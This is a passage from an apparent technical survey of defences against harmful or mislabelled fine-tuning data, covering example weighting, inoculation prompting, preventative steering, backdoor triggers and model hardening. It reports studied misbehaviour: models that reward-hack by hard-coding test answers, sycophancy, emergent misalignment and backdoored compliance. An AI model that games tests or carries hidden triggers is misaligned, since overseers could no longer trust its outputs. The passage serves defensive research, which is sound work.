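$$D^* = \frac{s^2}{2m} \log \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

When flipped pairs are rare, the threshold is higher, so the method needs stronger evidence before it swaps a pair. Suppose 20% of the pairs are flipped and $m$ equals $s$. The method would then miss 38% of the flipped pairs and wrongly swap 4.5% of the correct ones, leaving about 11% of the labels wrong. If further training doubles the distance between the curves, under 2% stay wrong. (These values of $m$ and $s$ are invented.)

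Kong and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the preference pairs in a dialogue dataset and trained Llama-2-7B on it. They measured reward accuracy, which reflects how well the trained model agrees with the test preferences. With 40% flipped, accuracy was 53.2% for ordinary DPO, 90.5% for robust DPO and 94.9% for DPO after PerpCorrect. On a harder dataset with a smaller model, the corresponding figures were 52.4%, 45.2% and 68.5%.

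At 40% noise, accuracy rose from 81.4% with ten trusted pairs to 95.4% with 50, but only to 96.0% with 200. The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, since it repeatedly trains a second model as large as the first and rescores the whole dataset each time.

### Remove or repair?

Kong and colleagues created their noise by swapping labels, so swapping them back was guaranteed to correct it. Real errors may not have such a simple fix. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four existing preference datasets with no added noise. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned version and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

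The best method overall removed a pair if more than half of six reward models scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, this raised the average score from 6.32 to 8.48, while swapping the two answers in those pairs lowered it to 3.18. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, removal gave 7.29 and swapping gave 7.01, compared with 6.00 for uncleaned data.

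Swapping may have done so badly on the safety data because in some pairs, like some that Hölder-DPO flagged, neither answer refuses a dangerous request. Removing pairs could also lower the score, which fell to 3.27 on PKU-SafeRLHF when the researchers removed only the pairs that all six models voted against. Several other methods also did worse than no cleaning on at least one dataset, so a developer would have to test a cleaning method on their own data.

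### Learning a weight for each example

Filters make a yes-or-no decision before training begins, when the developer knows least about how each example will affect the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, instead give every example a weight and adjust it as training proceeds. Their Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS) trains the model on the customer's file and a trusted set of refusals at the same time. Leaving out some constants, the loss is

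$$L = \sum_j \ell_j^{\text{safe}} + \sum_i \sigma_i \ell_i, \qquad \sigma_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the customer's example $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is its weight. After each step, the method changes $w_i$ in proportion to

$$-\sigma_i \Big( \ell_i - \sum_k \sigma_k \ell_k \Big)$$

An example gains weight if its loss is below the weighted average and loses weight if it is above. Because the model is also learning to refuse dangerous requests, a harmful answer keeps a relatively high loss. Suppose nine benign examples have a loss of 1, one harmful example has a loss of 3, and all ten have equal weights. The average is 1.2, so each benign $w_i$ rises by 0.02 units and the harmful one falls by 0.18.

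The method needs to compare each example with the average. Hu and colleagues show that if each weight depended only on its own example's loss, every weight would shrink, because every loss is positive. The model would stay safe but learn very little from the customer's data. The Bayesian part of the method adds random noise to the updates, so that the final weights are a sample from those that are plausible given the data.

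In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples of film-review sentiment, with 1,000 refusals as the trusted set. With 20% harmful data, the model gave harmful answers to 61.7% of dangerous requests after ordinary fine-tuning. BDS reduced this rate to 1.3%, and its task accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 92.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. With Booster, the strongest alternative, which prepares the model before the customer's data arrive, the rate was 25.5%.

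BDS remained effective at much higher shares of harmful data. When 90% of the data was harmful, judged harmfulness was 1.5% under BDS and 75.9% under Booster. When the customer's file was entirely harmful, judged harmfulness under BDS was 1.8%. Weighting cannot separate good examples from bad ones in that case, so the trusted refusals presumably provided most of the protection. In a test with 10% harmful data, as few as 100 trusted refusals kept judged harmfulness below 2%.

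A separate weight for each example is impractical for very large files, and the weights can't be applied to new data. Hu and colleagues therefore also trained a small network of 125 million parameters to predict an example's weight from its text. They trained it on film reviews and applied it to a news-classification file. After fine-tuning on that file with the predicted weights, the model gave harmful answers 2.8% of the time.

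Like the robust losses, BDS could penalise correct answers that are hard to learn, since they too have an above-average loss. The school mathematics results are reassuring, with accuracy of 18.3% with BDS and 15.2% without it. But most of the tasks were fairly uniform, and a file that mixed easy customer-service replies with obscure technical facts would better test whether the method neglects the facts.

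### Comparing each answer with a refusal

*Antibody*, by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), avoids part of this problem by comparing two answers to the same prompt. For each training example, it calculates how much more likely the model finds the target answer $y_i$ than a generic refusal $y_r$:

$$r_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_r \mid x_i)}$$

It then turns the scores into weights within each batch of $B$ examples:

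$$\omega_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. In a batch with three benign examples that each score 2 and one harmful example that scores −3, the harmful example gets 0.2% of the total weight at $\tau = 1$ and about 11% at $\tau = 5$.

This score can distinguish an unfamiliar answer from a harmful one even when the model assigns both the same low probability. Suppose both have a log-probability of −40. If the prompt asks for a product code, a refusal might have a log-probability of −45, so the answer scores 5. If the prompt asks for something dangerous, a refusal might have a log-probability of −5, so the answer scores −35.

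The weights depend on a model that changes during fine-tuning. If training on some harmful examples makes the model less likely to refuse, later harmful examples get more weight. To slow this, Nguyen and colleagues prepare the model before fine-tuning so that harmful examples produce small gradients. They also train it to keep refusing after a simulated harmful update.

Their experiments measured the effect of each step. After ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics mixed with 20% harmful data, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time. Reducing the harmful gradients in advance lowered this to 13.0%, adding the weights lowered it to 4.4%, and the extra refusal training lowered it to 1.2%. Adding the weights also reduced accuracy on the mathematics from 16.0% to 13.8%.

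The full method worked well on three of four tasks. The table gives the share of harmful answers followed by the task score, both in percent, when 20% of the data was harmful. The Lisa method alternates between the customer's examples and safety examples.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lisa | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 36.3 / 92.7 | 22.9 / 92.5 | 14.3 / 92.6 | 1.5 / 93.6 |
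| News topics | 34.6 / 85.4 | 20.9 / 84.5 | 15.9 / 86.7 | 1.2 / 87.3 |
| School mathematics | 23.9 / 10.9 | 5.9 / 9.2 | 9.1 / 16.3 | 1.2 / 15.1 |
| Open-ended instructions | 39.5 / 61.4 | 11.4 / 57.6 | 36.9 / 65.2 | 24.2 / 58.1 |

Antibody did much worse on open-ended instructions, which are closest to how people use a chatbot. One possible reason is that the score adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, so a long benign answer can score lower than a short harmful one. The researchers also trained for five times as many passes on this task, which gave the harmful examples more chances to take effect. They ran this experiment only once, so chance may also have played a part.

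The mathematics results held on two other models. Harmful answers fell from 14.5% to 0.6% on Qwen-2-7B and from 32.1% to 0.9% on Gemma-2-9B, and both models were slightly more accurate than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Antibody and BDS both identify harmful examples by their conflict with refusals. Both would probably miss insecure code or subtly wrong health advice, because a safety-trained model would not normally refuse the innocent questions that prompted them. The experiments used harmful answers to dangerous requests, so they do not show whether the example weights would prevent emergent misalignment.

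### Limiting how far the model can move

A developer who cannot identify the harmful examples can still make it harder for them to change the model. The simplest way is to mix in refusals, as SafeInstr does. If a filter has left 500 harmful examples in the data, lowering the noise rate among dangerous requests to 10% takes 4,500 refusals. But the developer rarely knows how many harmful examples remain. Hu and colleagues point out that mixing requires more safety data as the harmful share grows, unless the developer also reduces the weight of harmful examples.

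Besides using safety examples, Lisa adds a proximal term to its loss, a penalty that grows as the model's weights move away from an earlier version. A common form is $\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$, where $\theta_0$ is the earlier version and $\rho$ sets the strength. This form penalizes all changes of the same size equally, including those the customer's task needs, which may be why Lisa had the lowest task score in every row of the table. Lisa also had the fewest harmful answers on open-ended instructions, where Antibody's weights were least effective.

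Lisa's results also differ between papers. For Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on film reviews with 20% harmful data, Hu and colleagues report 39.1% harmful answers with Lisa and 61.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues report 22.9% and 36.3%. The two groups used different test prompts and training details, so a difference of a point or two between BDS and Antibody would not show that either method is better.

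Other methods constrain what the model computes instead of its weights. One called LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal representations. A developer could also penalise changes in its predictions. Suppose the original model gives token $k$ a probability of $r_k$ and the fine-tuned model gives it $p_k$. The loss on a target token $y$ is then

$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda \sum_k r_k \log \frac{r_k}{p_k}$$

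and the probabilities that minimise it are

$$p_y = \frac{1 + \lambda r_y}{1 + \lambda}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\lambda r_k}{1 + \lambda} \quad (k \neq y)$$

This is the same as training on one copy of the customer's example and $\lambda$ copies of the original model's own answer. The penalty therefore has the same effect as mixing in refusals, but it automatically applies to every prompt in the file. If a compliant token starts at 1%, its probability can rise to 51% with $\lambda = 1$ but only 11% with $\lambda = 9$.

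A correct product code that starts at 1% would also stop at 11%. Adaptive regularisation can avoid this by varying the strength of the penalty during training, with a large $\lambda$ when a batch looks dangerous and a small one otherwise. This still requires a detector, but its false alarms do less damage than a filter's, because the model can still learn something from a good example under a strong penalty. Harmful examples that the detector misses get almost no penalty, so the 500 left by the earlier filter would remain a problem.

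The developer can also limit the outcome directly, by requiring the model to keep refusing a trusted set of dangerous requests. An average limit may hide serious failures. If the loss on the refusal is zero for 980 requests and 5 for the other 20, the average is only 0.1, yet the model has almost stopped refusing those 20. A chance constraint, a standard tool in optimisation, instead limits how often the loss may exceed some level:

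$$\Pr\big(\ell^{\text{safe}} > c\big) \le \delta$$

With $c = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.5\%$, at most five of the 1,000 requests could have a refusal probability below about one half. The guarantee covers only requests like those in the trusted set, so a model can meet the constraint and still comply with a kind of dangerous request that is missing from the set.

### Harmful passages in otherwise good answers

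All the filters and weights above score whole examples. Some answers are mostly useful but contain a harmful passage, which a single score for the whole answer can hide. Suppose a 400-token answer has 380 ordinary tokens with a loss of 0.5 each and 20 harmful ones with a loss of 4 each. Its average loss is 0.68, well within the range for a slightly difficult benign answer. Removing the example would discard the 380 ordinary tokens, but keeping it would train the model on the 20 harmful ones.

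Developers can weight each token separately, for example by comparing its probability under two reference models, one with safety training and one without. If the model without safety training gives a token 30% and the safety-trained one gives it 0.3%, safety training has made that token a hundred times less likely, and the developer can leave it out of the loss. If a product code has a probability of 0.01% under both models, the ratio is 1 and the token stays in.

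However, safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so the safety-trained model may continue a harmful passage in the middle of a helpful reply almost as readily as the other model. The ratio would then again be close to 1. The comparison would work better with reference models that differ throughout an answer, which a developer could create by training one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on safe ones. The copy trained on harmful answers would itself be dangerous, and the comparison would still depend on whether that copy's training data resembled the harm in the customer's file.

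## Changing the training context so that the model does not adopt the bad behaviour

A developer can keep the bad examples in the training data and change the context in which the model learns from them. During training, the developer adds something that makes the bad behaviour likely, such as an instruction in the prompt or a vector in the model's activations, and removes it before anyone uses the model. The developer needs to know what kind of bad behaviour the data contain, but doesn't have to find which examples show it. Filters and example weights, by contrast, depend on telling harmful examples from good ones, and they often discard useful material along with the harmful.

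### Asking for the bad behaviour

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced the simplest version of this approach in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer edits the training prompts by adding an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, leaves the completions unchanged, and fine-tunes as usual. The prompts no longer include this instruction when the model is in use.

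The main example from Wichers and colleagues is a set of programming problems, each with one visible test. Suppose a problem asks for a function that finds the largest number in a list, and the test checks that the list 3, 9, 4 gives 9. The training answer is a function that always returns 9. This is a form of reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Ordinary fine-tuning on such answers teaches the model to cheat. To inoculate the model, the researchers added a line to each prompt such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case".

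The instruction makes the cheating more predictable, so training reinforces it less. To use invented numbers, if the model would normally give the token "9" a probability of 0.02, training pushes its logit up by 0.98. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.8, training pushes the logit up by only 0.2. The tokens that set up the function are about equally likely with or without the instruction, so the model still learns to write working Python. Anything the model does learn about cheating comes from prompts that ask for it, and affects ordinary prompts only to the extent that the network processes both kinds of prompt alike.

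Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B, a base model, on data in which every answer cheated. They counted a solution as correct if it passed the visible test and two hidden ones. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before fine-tuning. All four did better than the main baseline, which trains the model normally and adds a request for good behaviour only when the model is in use. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as one to avoid the language C#, did much worse.

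### What else the instruction can block

The method also worked on other behaviours, but its effect depended heavily on the wording. In one task, after training on conversations in which it praised a user's correct arithmetic, Gemma-2B tended to agree with wrong arithmetic too. Adding the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Training with instructions to praise the user made the model praise less afterwards, but it still agreed with wrong answers.

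Tan and colleagues showed that an instruction in the training prompts can keep a model from adopting one trait while it still learns another. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they included an instruction to use capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

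They also tried to prevent emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one subject to others. A single instruction describing the model as a malicious assistant greatly reduced it in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking, or odd tastes in art and music. The inoculated models still learned the narrow behaviour, so the model trained on insecure code still wrote it. The instruction described malice in general, and a developer who also wanted secure code would have needed a different one.

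Inoculation takes little extra work because it adds only a few words to each prompt. Wichers and colleagues also applied it to data without the bad behaviour, since developers may not know whether their data contains any. They found no significant drop in performance on any of their four tasks, although one model became worse at following instructions in general.

### Choosing an instruction

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that brings out the most bad behaviour before any training. A simple formula in their paper explains why. Let $T(M, C)$ be how strongly a model $M$ shows a trait in context $C$. The original model is $M_0$, and $C_s$ is a prompt with the instruction. Suppose training in that context continues until the trait matches its level in the data, $T^*$. The change on ordinary prompts is then

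$$\Delta T = k\,\big(T^* - T(M_0, C_s)\big)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

Suppose the data show cheating at a level of 90 on a scale of 100 and the original model is at 5. Ordinary training raises the model to 90. If the instruction alone brings the original model to 80 and $k = 1$, inoculated training adds only 10 points and the model ends at 15.

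The formula also shows how inoculation can block a trait the developer wants. If politeness is at 90 in the data and 20 in the original model, but the instruction happens to raise it to 60, then training adds only 30 points instead of 70. Wichers and colleagues saw this when they trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and empathetic. Asking for playfulness during training kept the model from learning playfulness. It also kept the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be warm.

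In four settings, the correlation between how well an instruction elicited the behaviour and how well it inoculated against it was between 0.57 and 0.90. One clear exception was Qwen-2-7B. None of the instructions made it cheat before training, yet inoculation worked on it, possibly because the model learned to follow instructions during fine-tuning.

### Backdoors with unknown triggers

A backdoor is harder to inoculate against because the developer doesn't know the trigger. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained a trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code whose prompts did not. Without inoculation, the model gave misaligned answers whenever the trigger appeared.

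The researchers then added the same instruction to all 12,000 examples. It described an assistant that is malicious only when the prompt contains an unusual token, without naming the token. This largely prevented the trigger from working. Even an instruction that mentioned only "an unusual behaviour" in response to an unusual token was effective. Instructions that described malice or unusual behaviour without mentioning a trigger were much less effective.

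This result is impressive because the developer did not need to know the trigger or which examples were poisoned. But the trigger was a conspicuous string of symbols, which fits the instruction's description of an unusual token well. If an attacker used an ordinary phrase or a topic as the trigger, the same instruction might not describe it. The poisoned examples also made up half the data, so the experiment does not show whether inoculation would work against a few hundred of them in a large dataset.

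### Use in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model trains on answers it writes itself, so an instruction to cheat also changes the answers it learns from. If the instruction raises the probability of a rewarded cheat from 0.01 to 0.5, the average training update towards the cheat becomes about 25 times as large. The model would therefore learn to cheat much sooner with the instruction than without it.

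MacDiarmid and colleagues nevertheless reported in 2025 that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). A 20% rate of misaligned answers, for example, would fall to between 2% and 5%. Dubiński and colleagues state that Anthropic has used the method in production training, which makes it one of the few defences against bad training outputs with a reported commercial use.

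One variant avoids encouraging the model to cheat while it writes its answers. The model answers ordinary prompts, and the developer adds the instruction only when training on those answers. Tan and colleagues cite Azarbal and colleagues, who found that changing the prompts this way can make the model exploit flawed rewards less.

### Adding the behaviour to the activations

Preventative steering replaces the instruction with a vector. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 together with persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions in a model's activations. To build one for "evil", a developer has a language model answer questions under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be the opposite. A separate judge keeps the answers that fit. The developer then runs the model to be trained on both sets, averages its activations over the tokens of the answers, and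 subtracts:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

During fine-tuning, the activation $h$ at a chosen layer becomes

$$\tilde{h} = h + \epsilon v$$

at every token, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength. After training the developer stops adding the vector.

A simplified example shows why adding evil during training makes a model less evil. Suppose the trait depended on a single number, the activation along $v$, and the model fitted the training data best when that number was 5. A model that starts at 0 would move to 5 in ordinary training. If the developer adds 2 throughout training, the model only has to move to 3, and if the developer adds 7, it has to move to −2. A model that already had the trait, starting at 5, would end up at the same values, so steering can also remove an existing trait. Real networks are far more complicated, but measurements of their activations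 after training follow this pattern quite well.

### Steering and inoculation compared

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared steering and inoculation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned the model on moderately or intensely evil answers, and GPT-4.1-mini rated how evil its replies to new questions were, from 0 to 100. They used a steering strength of $\epsilon = 2$, and for inoculation they picked one of three instructions at random for each example.

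| Measure | No defence | Steering | Inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score, moderate data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Evil score, intense data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Capital letters learned from the same data | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |
| Change in an evil trait the model already had | – | −61.0 | −0.7 |

Inoculation and steering score about the same on new evil, partly because the researchers matched their strengths. To do this, they used a version of the data written entirely in capitals, a harmless habit that a selective defence should let through. They chose the strongest inoculation setting that still let through at least half of the habit, then adjusted steering to match. That choice is why about half the capitals were lost. Stronger settings blocked nearly all the evil but also blocked the capitals, so both methods can substantially reduce performance.

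The last row of the table compares each defence with no defence when a model that had already learned the trait from intense data was trained on more of it. Steering removed most of the trait, but inoculation removed almost none. This makes sense if an instruction works by making the behaviour more likely before the model trains on it, because an evil model is already likely to give evil answers.

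Some of the gap came from using three instructions. With a single fixed instruction, as in the earlier papers, inoculation lowered a moderate existing trait by 4.8 points more than undefended training did, compared with 28.2 for steering. A single instruction also prevented new traits better than three did. After training on flattering answers, the sycophancy score was 94.1 without a defence, 41.1 with three instructions and an average of 5.6 with one.

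Steering is sometimes weaker than inoculation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was 55.8 after steering and 0.9 after inoculation. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering only reduced the hallucination score from 99.3 to 86.0. A developer would have to test both methods on the model and trait in question.

### Why these methods work

The usual explanation is that the instruction explains the behaviour away. Once the prompt accounts for the bad answer, the model has less reason to change its general habits. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) puts this into a formula. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, $C_0$ an ordinary prompt and $C_s$ the prompt with the instruction. The instruction raises the log-probability of a completion $y$ by

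$$A = \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid C_s)}{\pi_0(y \mid C_0)}$$

Training on flawed data is like giving an answer $y$ a reward $r$ equal to $\beta$ times the log of how many times more common $y$ is in the data than in the model's own answers, where $\beta$ is a scaling factor. With the instruction in the prompt, the data is compared with what the model would write under that instruction. The remaining reward is $r - \beta A$, where $A$ is the log of the factor by which the instruction raises the probability of $y$. If a bad answer is eight times as common in the data and the instruction makes it eight times as likely, no reward remains. If the instruction only doubles its probability, two thirds of the reward remains. For preference data, the instruction has to raise the probability of the wrongly preferred answer by a larger factor than that of the rejected one.

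An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this account. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The training instruction "You are Bob" then kept the model from learning to speak Spanish from the data about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. The same method had a weaker effect with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

Before training, Grant and colleagues measured an average loss per token of 3.70 on the evil answers. The inoculation instructions lowered it to 3.36, while neutral instructions raised it slightly to 3.83. Both results fit the explanation. But steering raised the loss to 3.97 at the strength used in the comparison, and stronger steering gave even better protection. Steering therefore can't work only by making the data less surprising.

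The gradient helps explain the difference. The loss changes with the steering strength at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \langle \nabla_{h_t} L,\, v \rangle$$

which is also a measure of how training pushes the activations along $v$. If adding more of the vector would lower the loss, training pushes the model towards the trait. Past the point where the loss is lowest, which was at $\epsilon = 0.75$ in this experiment, training pushes the model away from it. At $\epsilon = 2$ the vector supplies more evil than the data contain, and the model learns to compensate. Inoculation moved the push close to zero without reversing it.

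To test whether this push matters, Grant and colleagues changed it by hand during training, without a vector or instruction. When they forced it to point away from evil, the score after training on evil data was 0.5 instead of 90.0. Forcing it towards evil gave a score of 97.7 even on harmless data, though it also made the answers much less coherent. But removing the push entirely left the score at 89.6, so the model can learn the trait in other ways. Removing it under inoculation also changed nothing. The push is therefore one cause of steering's effect, but it explains little about inoculation.

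The content of the instruction or vector used in training clearly matters. In the experiments by Grant and colleagues, neutral instructions left 95% of the evil score in place, random sentences left 97%, and a random vector of the same length as the persona vector left 98%. If these methods worked only because the model ties the behaviour to the training context and doesn't show it elsewhere, any distinctive instruction should work.

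Context still plays some part, since most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared when the researchers tested the defended models with a different system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) from the one used in training. The two explanations are also compatible, because an instruction that makes bad answers likely leaves the model with less to learn, and the model may associate what it does learn with that instruction.

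### When the behaviour comes back

If the model attaches the behaviour to the instruction, an inoculation prompt is a kind of backdoor trigger that the developer has deliberately planted. Prompts other than the exact instruction can also trigger the behaviour, which makes the problem more serious. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts of a similar form, including innocent ones and ones with the opposite meaning, brought back emergent misalignment in models inoculated on three different datasets.

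Tan and colleagues had already seen a case of this. A short system prompt about writing code made models inoculated on insecure code give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. (The paper gives the prompt as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another.)

Inoculating earlier in training has the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) adds the instruction during midtraining, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, and uses an invented token to mark the bad behaviour. On one set of test questions, the misalignment score was 0.21 with the ordinary prompt, 0.38 with a prompt about a sandbox, 0.43 with one about a simulation, and 0.51 with one that mentioned quarantine. Prompts that said the marker did not apply still often produced misaligned answers.

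The wording of a prompt may be a poor guide to whether it will bring back the suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's activations just before it answered with its activations in the inoculated training context. The more similar they were, the more of the behaviour returned. Similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in wording or meaning. The study covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models and shows only a correlation, but a developer could still use the measure to choose which prompts to test.

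Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to comply with requests for the unwanted behaviour. One of them, a Qwen2.5 base model trained on cheating code, also complied with more of the dangerous requests in StrongREJECT. The researchers suggest adding refusals to the training data to prevent this.

Inoculation may leave less hidden misalignment in production training. Dubiński and colleagues found less of it, though still some, when the model trained on its own answers or when the data included reasoning. They think Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably has both features. They add that inoculation can be worth using even where it leaves hidden misalignment, provided the developer doesn't treat a model's good answers to standard questions as proof that it is safe.

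### Leaving some examples uninoculated

When every training prompt asks for the bad behaviour, the training data doesn't show how the model should behave without that request. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with stratified inoculation, which pairs a small number of clean examples with a variety of ordinary prompts, including some that explicitly reject the bad behaviour. All the other examples get the inoculation instruction.

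In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, and the researchers repeated each about five times so that they made up 25% of training, while keeping the total amount of training the same. The label noise rate was 100% under the inoculation instruction and zero under every other prompt, so the model had direct evidence of which prompts should not lead to the bad behaviour.

They tested this on six combinations of a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as technical vocabulary in harmful financial advice, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In all six cases, the models showed less of the unwanted trait on ordinary prompts than with standard inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted trait. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three cases that involved harmful advice. Repeating the clean examples but inoculating them like the rest helped less, so part of the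 improvement came from the ordinary prompts. However, averaged over all the prompts tested, the models still showed more of the unwanted trait than models trained only on clean data.

Labelling bad examples as clean substantially increased leakage, but inoculating good examples by mistake made little difference. A developer can therefore use a strict filter that labels as clean only the examples most likely to be good, which is easier than finding nearly every harmful example in a large dataset. The clean set can be small, since repeating clean examples reduced leakage even when they made up only 1% of the original data.

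The model will still misbehave if someone uses the inoculation instruction. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this misbehaviour by replacing some of the bad answers under the instruction with good ones. Replacing half of them roughly halved the misbehaviour, as we would expect from a model that reproduces the proportions in its data. They also trained models to misbehave mainly when the instruction came with a password, which a provider could delete from users' requests. This wouldn't help against someone who had the weights and knew the password.

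### Behaviour that a prompt cannot bring out

Inoculation has a more basic problem with harmful completions. A safety-trained model typically refuses instructions to do something dangerous, so the harmful completion stays unlikely even when the prompt asks for it, and the instruction does little to reduce the pressure on the model to change during training. Inoculation may therefore be less effective at preserving safety training when that training was strong to begin with.

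Riché and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on three behaviours that their instructions could not elicit: hate speech in a safety-trained model, flattery in a base model that followed instructions unreliably, and writing in a cipher the model didn't know. It was among the weakest methods they tried, and it failed to stop the model from learning the hate speech or the cipher. Preventative steering worked well in two of the three cases. These results conflict somewhat with those of Wichers and colleagues, who succeeded with inoculation on Qwen-2-7B even though it also ignored their instructions at first. Failing to elicit a behaviour is therefore a warning sign, but not proof, that inoculation will fail.

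Their alternative, the inoculation adapter, is a low-rank adapter that the developer first trains on examples of the bad behaviour alone, which can come from an unrelated source. The developer then freezes its weights and keeps it attached while training a second adapter on the customer's data. Because the first adapter already produces the bad behaviour, training pushes the second less strongly towards it. The developer then removes the first adapter and releases the model with only the second.

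Averaged over nine combinations of traits, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or steering did. A version with learned gates, which weaken the first adapter where it isn't needed, kept about as much of the wanted traits as steering did and suppressed the unwanted ones more. These averages have wide uncertainty, and Riché and colleagues don't claim to know how large the advantage is. A random adapter of the same size gave about the same result as no defence, so the adapter has to contain the bad behaviour for the method to work.

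The first adapter is removed before the model is used, so no prompt can bring it back. In three tests where related or opposite prompts could still trigger the behaviour after inoculation prompting, they could not trigger it after training with the basic adapter. The gated version left weak triggers in one test, and a third version, which also gates the second adapter, left clearer ones in two. The researchers also used an automated auditor to search for prompts that produced harmful answers. It found none that worked better on models trained with the basic or gated adapters than on the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence that few hidden triggers remained.

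Using an adapter takes more work than using an instruction, because the developer has to collect examples of the bad behaviour and train on them separately. If the behaviour is compliance with dangerous requests, the developer also has to keep that adapter secret, because anyone who attached it to the model would probably get answers to those requests.

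## Hardening a model before harmful data arrives

Anyone who downloads an open model can skip all the defences described so far. The developer's only option is to harden the model before release, so that later harmful fine-tuning has less effect. Companies that run fine-tuning services can also use hardening, and they need to do it only once.

Most hardening methods simulate some of the damage that harmful training does and train the model to withstand it. The simulation ranges from a small shift in the activations, which takes the least compute, to a whole attack run at every step, which takes the most. The results below come mainly from the teams that built the defences, and independent testers have since found attacks that defeat some of these defences.

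### Keeping refusals stable

One of the first methods, *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, early 2024), grew out of measurements of a model's activations on its original safety examples before and after fine-tuning on a customer's file. The more harmful examples the file contained, the further the activations moved. The researchers suspected that this drift made the model stop refusing.

Vaccine adds a disturbance $\epsilon$ to the output of every layer during safety training, choosing the disturbance that does most to raise the loss $L$ on refusals. It then trains the weights $w$ to refuse anyway:

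$$\min_w \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(w, \epsilon)$$

The limit $\rho$ sets the total size of the disturbance. Each training step takes two passes through the model. The first finds the gradient $g_l$ of the loss with respect to the output of each layer $l$, which gives the worst disturbance to a first approximation:

$$\epsilon_l = \rho \, \frac{g_l}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

Here $g$ is the gradients of all the layers joined into one vector. In a model with two layers whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, $g$ has length 5, so $\rho = 2$ gives disturbances of length 1.2 and 1.6. The second pass computes the loss with these disturbances added and updates the weights. Since the disturbances raise the loss by about $\rho \lVert g \rVert$, Vaccine in effect penalises refusals that a small shift in the activations would undo.

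The second pass nearly doubles the time per step on Llama-2-7B, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds. *Vaccine* reports only 0.12 gigabytes of extra memory, but *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) calls the extra memory significant, because Vaccine stores activations and gradients for every layer. Targeted Vaccine disturbs only selected layers to use less memory.

The researchers tested Vaccine by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples of film-review sentiment, 10% of them harmful. Vaccine lowered the share of harmful answers from 55.2% to 48.2%, while task accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.8%. With 20% harmful data, the improvement shrank to 3.4 points. The vaccinated model already gave harmful answers 43.8% of the time before it saw any customer data, which accounts for much of the remaining harm. A larger $\rho$ gave more protection, but accuracy fell to 89.0% at the highest setting tested.

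### Removing what the model knows about harmful text

A model can refuse reliably and still have everything it needs to write the harmful answer. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that ordinary safety training mostly routes around harmful abilities without removing them, which is why fine-tuning recovers them so quickly. Their method, RepNoise, tries to destroy the information in the activations that a later attack would build on. Its loss has three parts:

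$$L = \ell_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \ell_{\text{harmful}}$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's abilities. The middle part measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, layer by layer. Pure noise would contain no information about the text, so later layers could not use it to predict a harmful answer. The last part has a minus sign, so training makes harmful answers less likely.

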